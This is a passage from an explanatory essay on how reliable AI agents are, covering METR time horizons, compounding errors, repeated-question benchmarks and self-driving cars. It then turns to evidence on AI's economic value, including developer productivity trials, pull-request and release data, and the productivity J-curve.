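Part of this result comes from the definition of consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task a fraction *p* of the time, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency of outcome as (2*p* − 1)². The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. An agent that improves from 10% to 90% on every task therefore scores 0.64 both before and after, even though it has become far more useful. The researchers wanted a measure independent of capability, and they admit that their way of separating the two is subjective. Their finding is good evidence that higher accuracy does not fix everything else, but weaker evidence that agents have become no more dependable in the everyday sense.

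The reliability a user needs depends on who catches the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a good assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. Programmers could adopt coding assistants early because they read the code before using it.

The cost of the worst failures also matters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Suppose one agent fails on 10% of tasks and each failure costs $10 to fix, an average of $1 per task. Another agent fails on only 1% of tasks, but one in a hundred of its failures wipes a database and costs $100,000. Its failures cost an average of about $10 per task, ten times as much as the first agent's.

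### How errors add up

If any mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. It completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, and 90% of the time if it is 99.9% reliable.

The same reasoning applies to METR's time horizons, usually given as the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model with a 50% horizon of *H* were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of work, it would complete a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*H*). The longest task it could complete with probability *p* would then take a person *H* × log₂(1/*p*).

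*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest results, which put the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The table applies the formula to that figure.

| Success rate required | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
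| 99.9% | 2 minutes |

A model that can do more than three days' work with 50% reliability could therefore be trusted with less than half an hour of work at 99% reliability. But this gap may not last very long. By the same formula, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours after about six doublings. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, so that would take about 22 months if the trend held and applied equally at both success rates.

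*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR publishes time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates but not at 99%. Measuring the 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar because the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

### Are the mistakes independent?

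The formula overestimates GPT-5's 80% horizon. METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes if the failure rate is constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of notes on the forum LessWrong, reports that the measured 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 5 hours instead of the 8.7 hours the formula gives.

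METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results rather than assuming a constant failure rate. Such a curve through GPT-5's two horizons gives it about a 24% chance of completing a nine-hour task, compared with 6% under the constant-rate formula. The formula therefore overstates GPT-5's reliability on short tasks and understates it on long ones. On this curve, the 50% and 99% horizons are about eight doublings apart, or nearly two and a half years of progress at the current pace.

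The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of tasks, rather than two thirds.

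Agents can also repair their own mistakes. An agent that goes wrong at 1% of steps but corrects nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing a hundred-step task from 37% to 90%. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes most of the growth in those horizons to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, reasoning and tool use. This is also a reason for caution about the lack of progress that Rabanser and colleagues found.

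An agent can correct an error only if it detects it. A crash is easy to detect, but the agent may miss a plausible wrong number in a report however many times it rereads it. Trying again also doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google researchers in November, tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered each question six times. To pass a family, a model had to get all four questions right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

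| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored between 96% and 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to pass whole families of questions. The second standard is so strict that a model with 23 correct answers out of 24 scores only 33% for that family, because four answers drawn at random from the six to the question it once got wrong will usually include the wrong one.

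Mistakes also cluster. If errors were independent, a model that was right on about 97% of tries would have roughly a 60% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, but the best models managed 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra made almost all of its remaining mistakes every time, so extra tries raised its score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a much weaker model, gained 15 points from extra tries because it made many of its mistakes on some tries but not others. Averaged over all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to repeated errors and half to variation between runs.

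Failing one question hardly predicted failure on a close variant of it. When one of the twelve best models failed a question in a family of four similar ones, it usually got the other three right every time. A user who has seen a model answer one question correctly therefore cannot be sure that it will answer a similar one correctly. Asking another company's model to check the answer may not help much, since different models often failed the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

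Errors in reading pictures, such as miscounting or misjudging a position, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning improved the models' mathematics far more than their reading of pictures. With less reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for passing whole families of questions fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision questions.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had answered incorrectly, so the exam cannot measure how often AI fails on ordinary simple questions. Individual testers got 91% of the main questions right, less than the best models did on one try, even though the researchers had already removed questions that too many people failed. Nobody asked the same person the same question four times, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. People did best on pictures and worst on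 logic and arithmetic, while models did the reverse, so a supervisor who expects AI to make human mistakes will check the wrong parts of its work.

### From tests to real work

The 27-hour horizon is uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in its analysis had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would put the true figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each version of the analysis.

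However, equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

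Real work is harder still. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

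A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about nine in ten three-hour tasks on METR's scale, so 46% looks surprisingly low. This is partly because METR measures how long a task takes a skilled newcomer, while OpenAI's researchers already know their code and one another, so three hours of their work might take a newcomer days. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

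The writer Ramez Naam thinks the difference discredits the popular charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he says that estimates on METR's scale at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. But the longer figures are estimates based on models' scores on an index of other benchmarks, not METR's measurements. METR had also said that horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as "three days of an employee's job", but it does not show that progress is slow, especially as OpenAI's own success rate doubled in seven months.

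An agent with a 46% success rate saves time only if its work is quick enough to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the researcher redoes every failure from scratch, the average time per task is about 2 hours 7 minutes, which saves 53 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to about 3 hours 37 minutes, which is 37 minutes longer than doing the task without the agent.

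An AI agent's success rate at programming depends on what counts as success. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software project maintainers judged AI-written code changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, and would have rejected about half of them. METR cautions that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work in response to comments.

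*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code change. In version 1.1, graders combined hidden tests with a checklist that the maintainers wrote, which covered whether the change broke anything else and followed the project's conventions (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A low score may mean that a model's work is inconsistent, or that it consistently falls short of a high standard. These problems need different remedies, since a second attempt helps only with inconsistency.

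In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led its general index of capabilities.

### Self-driving cars

For years, self-driving cars could drive, but nobody could rely on them. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to put cars without steering wheels into taxi service by 2021. Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. None of these predictions came true on schedule, with the possible exception of Brin's. Google's former project, now called Waymo, ran a trial in Phoenix in 2017, but it kept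 a person behind the wheel.

An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a little over a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco.

Good demonstrations led people to expect too much because they were too short to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every thousand miles. It will complete 99% of ten-mile trips without one, so a demonstration will almost certainly go well. But a fleet of these cars making half a million such trips a week would make about 5,000 dangerous mistakes each week.

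Waymo's driverless cars now give roughly half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). The company opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is enough driving to compare injuries but not deaths, because American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, or only about three over that distance.

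On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one of them (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

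The freeway incident also shows why repeated errors matter. When a human driver misreads a road closure, the mistake is usually limited to one car, but cars that run the same software may all make it. A regulator can therefore have good reason to stop the whole fleet even if its average crash rate is excellent. Once engineers find a fix, though, they can apply it to every car.

People who lost faith in self-driving cars around 2018 were much like the speech recognition sceptics of the 1990s. They were right to doubt the promised dates, and often particular companies, but wrong if they concluded that driverless taxis would never work. The number of miles between serious mistakes would have been a better guide than the missed deadlines, because it could improve for years before the cars were reliable enough to run without a driver.

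Investors who believed self-driving cars would eventually work could still lose everything, as Argo's did, and Waymo survived partly because Alphabet could fund it for more than a decade. AI agents may become reliable enough to use sooner after they can first do a task, since most software tasks, unlike a crash on the road, can be repeated or undone. But an agent that controls bank accounts or power stations could, like a car, make mistakes that can't be undone.

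### When one success is enough

In mathematics, by contrast, an unreliable system can be very valuable. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that any success rate is transformative when the task is making scientific breakthroughs, and a higher rate is a bonus. For example, a system with a 1% chance of proving a theorem would almost certainly succeed at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a computer can easily check the proofs and discard the failures.

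Making many attempts and keeping one that passes a check works only if the checker is trustworthy, failures do no harm and the attempts are not all wrong in the same way. Mathematics meets the first two conditions unusually well, which helps to explain how AI can settle famous open problems while models still miscount coffee mugs. It can often meet the third too, because a proof checker shows which step failed, so the system can try something else. Driverless cars do not meet the second condition, because a crash causes harm even if a later journey succeeds.

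The disagreement about transformative AI is partly about whether AI research can tolerate a high failure rate. If AI can generate thousands of ideas for improving itself and test them automatically, it could make rapid progress even if most of the ideas are bad. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. But a failed proof wastes little computing time, whereas a failed training experiment can tie up expensive chips for weeks. A 1% success rate that would be excellent in mathematics could make such experiments impractical, so an AI doing this research also needs the judgement to choose good ones.

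METR has begun to test this judgement. It asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish because there is no automatic way to tell whether the work is good.

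## Economic value: what firms and economies have gained so far

Even a reliable AI system may earn its user very little. People who argue about AI's economic value often use one word, "productivity", for several different things:

- Task speed is how quickly a person finishes one piece of work.
- Output is how much finished work reaches customers.
- Profit is what a company keeps after paying its costs.
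- Productivity growth is how fast output per hour of work rises across an economy, after allowing for inflation.
- Benefit to users is how much more a product is worth to people than they pay for it.

A firm can work faster without producing more, and produce more without earning more. Suppose drafting takes up half of a translation agency's working time, and AI makes drafting twice as fast. Each job now takes three quarters as long, so the agency could finish a third more jobs. If customers send no extra work, output stays the same. If they send more, but rival agencies use the same software, competition may push prices down by a quarter. The agency then does a third more work for the same revenue, and its clients get the whole gain.

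The change would barely show up in national statistics. If industries that produce 3% of national income became a third more productive over five years, productivity across the economy would grow about 0.2 percentage points a year faster. And if some clients switched to a free chatbot, they would benefit, but the agency's measured output would fall.

### The 95% claim

The most famous figure cited against AI's value, a 95% failure rate for companies' generative AI pilots, comes from a report by NANDA, an MIT project on AI agents. *MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* (Estrada, 2025) introduced it to Fortune readers in August 2025. Dozens of other outlets repeated it, and many people took it to mean that 95% of business AI projects had earned nothing.

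Wiblin later read the report and found that the figure meant something else. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had looked into AI tools made for a specific business purpose, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully put one into regular use. So 80% had never run a pilot, and about a quarter of those that had were successful. The standard for success was also high, because a tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months.

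The sample was 52 interviews and a survey of another 153 people. If the 5% success rate comes from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three companies. Three successes out of 52 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. Wiblin's corrected figure, that a quarter of pilots succeed, is hardly better established than the claim that 95% fail, because three successes in ten pilots are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

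Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) complained that the 95% figure appears in a single sentence of the MIT NANDA report, with no data behind it. The report's four authors were also developing AI agents, and they recommended agents, including their own project, as the remedy for the failures they described. Sceptics used the figure against AI companies, but it was originally part of an argument for buying a different kind of AI. Wiblin accepts that the four probably believe in what they are building.

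Staff at more than 90% of the companies regularly used general chatbots for work. The NANDA report gave this little weight, on the grounds that such tools helped individuals without affecting profit. Wiblin compares this to saying that a faster van does nothing for a delivery company. But a faster van raises profit only if there are more parcels to deliver or the company can manage with fewer drivers, and even then competitors with the same vans may force it to cut its prices. The report correctly separated individual speed from profit, but it was wrong to treat every project without a quick effect on profit as a failure.

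Ten weeks later, people spread an apparently opposite result just as eagerly. *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst, 2025), a report by the Wharton business school and the consultancy GBK Collective, found that 75% of enterprises were already seeing a positive return on generative AI. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) set this finding beside the 95% figure. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can get a small positive return from chatbots while a custom tool has no marked effect on its profit. Neither figure is a good basis for judging what AI is worth.

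### Are programmers faster?

Programming offers better evidence, since researchers can time the work and measure the output. In a randomised trial METR ran between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

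News coverage focused on the slowdown. METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and suspected that "AI slows down developers" might not be true in general. The participants knew their own code extremely well, so an assistant had less to add. Their poor judgement of their own speed matters more widely, because many claims about AI's value rely on people's own estimates of how much it helps them.

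In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took these ten 18% less time with AI and took the newcomers 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

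By then many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them do the work unaided, and one said he avoided tasks that would take him twenty hours alone but two with AI. Leaving out such tasks can hide even a large speedup. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time and one twenty-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, but the measured saving is zero if the developer keeps the long task out of the trial.

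METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers pickier, and some of them had trouble recording their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the results and found a speedup of 6% overall, and about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour AI.

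Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the two studies covered different people and the trial measured speed rather than value. But METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

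### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is added.

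The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues found little sign that developers had inflated the count by splitting one change into several, since the median change grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. By this measure, AI raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better AI models could have caused it, but so could any other company-wide change, so the true effect lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

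The direct cost was small. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026. That is about $37 for each extra pull request if AI caused the whole increase, and about $61 if it caused only the smaller part of the increase. Before AI, a pull request took a developer roughly a working day. The cost figures leave out other tools and, more importantly, the time people spent checking the extra code.

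Code review came under strain because pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped by using AI for review as well. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Other companies and projects are under similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common.

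The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would not detect code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years. The study also does not show whether customers wanted the extra features or paid more for them. Because the company did not limit spending on AI tools and had plenty of new code, He and colleagues consider their result closer to an upper bound than an average.

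### From writing code to shipping it

In a much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far such gains reach by tracking more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers using three generations of tools together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

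| What they counted | Level after adopting AI (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

People may start using a new tool just when they are about to work harder, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on two coding tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for the AI agents that work alongside a programmer. So most of the increase is probably real. However, lines of code are a poor measure of it because AI writes wordier code.

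The gap between 180% more commits and 30% more releases is slightly exaggerated. Agents that work alone cannot publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues left them out of the release figure but included them in the commit figure. Without these agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

Even the additional releases may not have benefited anyone. The researchers studied Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. In most of them, the number of new apps rose sharply from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of apps with hardly any users rose. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the value could be.

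### Why most of the gain gets stuck

A bottleneck can turn a very large gain at one stage into a modest one at the end. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, reviewing, testing and publishing take the other 64%. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so a team can make 1/0.77 = 1.3 times as many releases. The 36% is an illustration chosen to reproduce the observed 30%, not an estimate by Demirer and colleagues. The table shows what the same sum gives in other cases.

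| Speed of coding | Speed of everything else | Extra releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Unchanged | 30% |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 48% |
| Instant | Unchanged | 56% |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 80% |
| 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 180% |

Even if coding were instant, the team would ship only 56% more releases. Making the rest of the work about 1.6 times as fast would help as much as making coding 2.8 times as fast. An AI that reviews code moderately well could therefore be worth more than another big improvement in writing it.

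Demirer and colleagues use a more pessimistic model. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between code and later human effort is 0.25. This means that if code becomes 1% cheaper relative to people's time, teams use only about 0.25% more of it for each hour of that time. If the amount of code grows by a factor *A* and the human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output there grows by a factor of

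(*θA*⁻³ + 1 − *θ*)^(−1/3)

where *θ* is the percentage by which output would rise if there were 1% more code to start with. Treating the whole path from commits to releases as one stage, *θ* has to be about 0.57 for a 2.8-fold increase to produce 30% more releases. Unlimited code would then produce only 33% more.

The two calculations fit the same observation but give different results if coding becomes faster still, because only the first allows programmers to spend the time they save on reviewing and testing. In practice people do change how they work, as the company in He and colleagues' study did, so 33% is probably too low a ceiling. Both calculations also assume that AI never learns to do the later stages. Agents that work alone have already begun to, since they raised the number of pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%.

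### Profits and jobs

Outside software, most of the evidence comes from surveys and company accounts. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Eighty percent of those who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. But only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025, even though more organisations were using AI on a large scale.

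The gains may still have grown, because a company whose contribution rose from 0.5% to 3% would count once in both years. But the share reporting a significant contribution, of at least 5%, also stayed flat, at about 6%. The 80% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

Some of what companies gain from AI comes at other companies' expense. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy some software because it could build its own with coding agents. The first company saves money, the software company loses a sale, and total profits may not change.

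Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found no sign by the end of June 2026 that profit margins were rising outside the technology sector (*AI: The ROI Runway Could Be Long Outside the Tech Sector*). He argued that the share prices of AI companies depend entirely on those margins eventually rising, because customers who gain nothing will not keep paying. Hospitals, banks and drug companies must first rebuild their procedures and satisfy privacy rules. According to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech...*, Slok said many AI shares face a painful repricing if the benefits take five years to arrive instead of five months. Margins are a good test for investors, but they are a poor measure of AI's value to society because competition can lead firms to pass the whole saving on to customers.

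Employment is even harder to interpret. Burleigh (2026) reported in *Apollo chief economist says there’s ‘zero evidence’ AI is killing jobs* that Slok said in June there was "zero evidence" that AI was destroying jobs and thought it was creating them. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only about half that share reported in 2026 that it had. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. Employment would stay stable if AI were not very useful, but also if it made workers so productive that companies sold more and kept everyone on, or if companies were slow to reorganise.

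### Electric motors, computers and the J-curve

Some useful technologies have taken decades to raise productivity. The best-known case is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half.

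In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but brought few other benefits. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest. That required a new factory, so owners whose old factories still made money had good reason to wait. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

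In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox. American productivity growth rose sharply in the mid-1990s but slowed again about a decade later. Slok quoted Solow's remark in February 2026, when he similarly found AI missing from the economic data (Ma (2026)).

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a related effect in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a major technology have to retrain staff, clean up their data and redesign their procedures. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the results as output, so measured productivity falls at first.

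Suppose a company with 100 staff produces goods worth $10 million a year, then assigns ten employees to reorganise its work around AI. Output drops to $9 million, and measured productivity falls by 10% even though the ten are building something valuable. Two years later they return to their old jobs and the company produces $12 million. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, and the fall and rise look like the letter J on a graph. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity in 2017 about 16% above the official figure, though this gap had built up over decades.

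He and colleagues found a pattern in their company that resembles David's factories. AI raised output by 44% in collections of code the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been chance. The company's main program dates from 2012 and, like a factory built around shafts and belts, may not have been laid out to suit the new tool. The newer code also used more modern programming languages, which may explain the difference better than age does.

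The evidence is mixed on whether people need time to learn how to use AI. In a study by He and colleagues, developers gained more as they used AI more, but saw no extra gain after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Early users of autocomplete did not improve over several months while the underlying model stayed the same, whereas early users of Claude Code gained sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. Today's AI will become more valuable as people adapt to it if the gains come from learning, but if they come from better models, waiting will help only as long as AI keeps improving.

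### If the gains are invisible, is AI overhyped?

Researchers have found that programmers using AI produce more code, more completed changes and somewhat more releases. Sceptics often argue that AI must be overhyped because nobody can find its economic benefits, but these gains show that the premise is false for programming. There was no benefit to find in profit margins outside technology in mid-2026, and there may be none in the number of people using new apps.

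It also assumes that large gains would already show up in the figures people check. But a big improvement in a small industry can barely change national productivity, and a gain that goes to customers may not raise profit margins. Demirer and colleagues' evidence on apps is harder to dismiss because they looked directly at use and found no increase, though three months is a short time for a new app to attract users.

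The next assumption is that past gains are a guide to future ones. METR's first trial tested the tools of early 2025, and the NANDA pilots mostly used models from 2024. Someone who cites either as evidence about AI in December 2026 needs to explain why the improvement since then does not matter. The best explanation available is the bottleneck calculation, in which speeding up coding from 2.8 to 10 times its original speed would raise releases only from 30% to 48% above their old level.

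Finally, a promise is hype only if it exceeded the evidence available at the time. When the company in He and colleagues' study announced its target in June 2025, controlled experiments had found speedups of 21 to 56% on isolated tasks, and METR was about to report a slowdown. Anyone who told shareholders then to count on a doubling was hyping AI, even though pull requests at this company did double. By contrast, a forecaster who gave transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2030 made no promise about hospital profit margins in 2026, so flat margins do little to refute that forecast.

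The lack of expected gains so far is good evidence against promises of quick profits, but much weaker evidence about what AI will be worth in ten years.

### What would count against the delay argument

The argument that AI's gains are merely delayed can be used to explain away almost any disappointing result. Its famous examples suffer from survivorship bias, since they are technologies that did eventually pay off, and a technology that never pays off would look the same in its early years. Slok was noncommittal about whether AI was on a J-curve, saying "Maybe not." Anyone who believes the gains are only delayed should be able to name results that would change their mind.

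Companies that have already reorganised around AI could provide one such result. If David was right, they should pull ahead of similar companies that only bought subscriptions. McKinsey reports that its high performers redesign their workflows around AI, but it picked those companies for their results, so it could not show how many others did the same and gained nothing. A fair test would choose companies by how thoroughly they had reorganised, then compare their profits and prices over several years. If the reorganised companies had no advantage by the end of the decade, the comparison with electric motors would look weak.

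The J-curve can explain low productivity only if companies are also making hidden investments, by spending a good deal of staff time on retraining and redesign. A company that pays a monthly fee for AI and changes nothing else builds no hidden asset that could raise its productivity later.

Software could provide an answer sooner, because some companies have already relieved the bottleneck in code review. If they keep producing twice as many changes without attracting more users, charging more or cutting costs, then review was not holding them back, and most of the extra code was probably not worth much.

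A long delay is also a problem for people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. Electric motors took about forty years from Edison's power station to the productivity surge of the 1920s. If AI took even half as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT, its full effect would arrive in the early 2040s, long after today's chips had worn out. Optimists reply that AI, unlike a motor, can do some of the reorganising itself. The company in He and colleagues' study gives them some support, because within months of the target being set, automated reviewers were checking more of its code than people were. Factory owners took decades to get rid of their shafts and belts, partly because they also had to put up new buildings.

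## Human use: how fast people adopt AI and what they do with it

Factory owners could buy electric motors decades before they rebuilt their factories around them. Diffusion, the spread of an invention through working practices and institutions, includes the rebuilding as well as the purchase. Whether AI transforms society in a few years or over several decades depends largely on how long diffusion takes and whether AI can shorten it.

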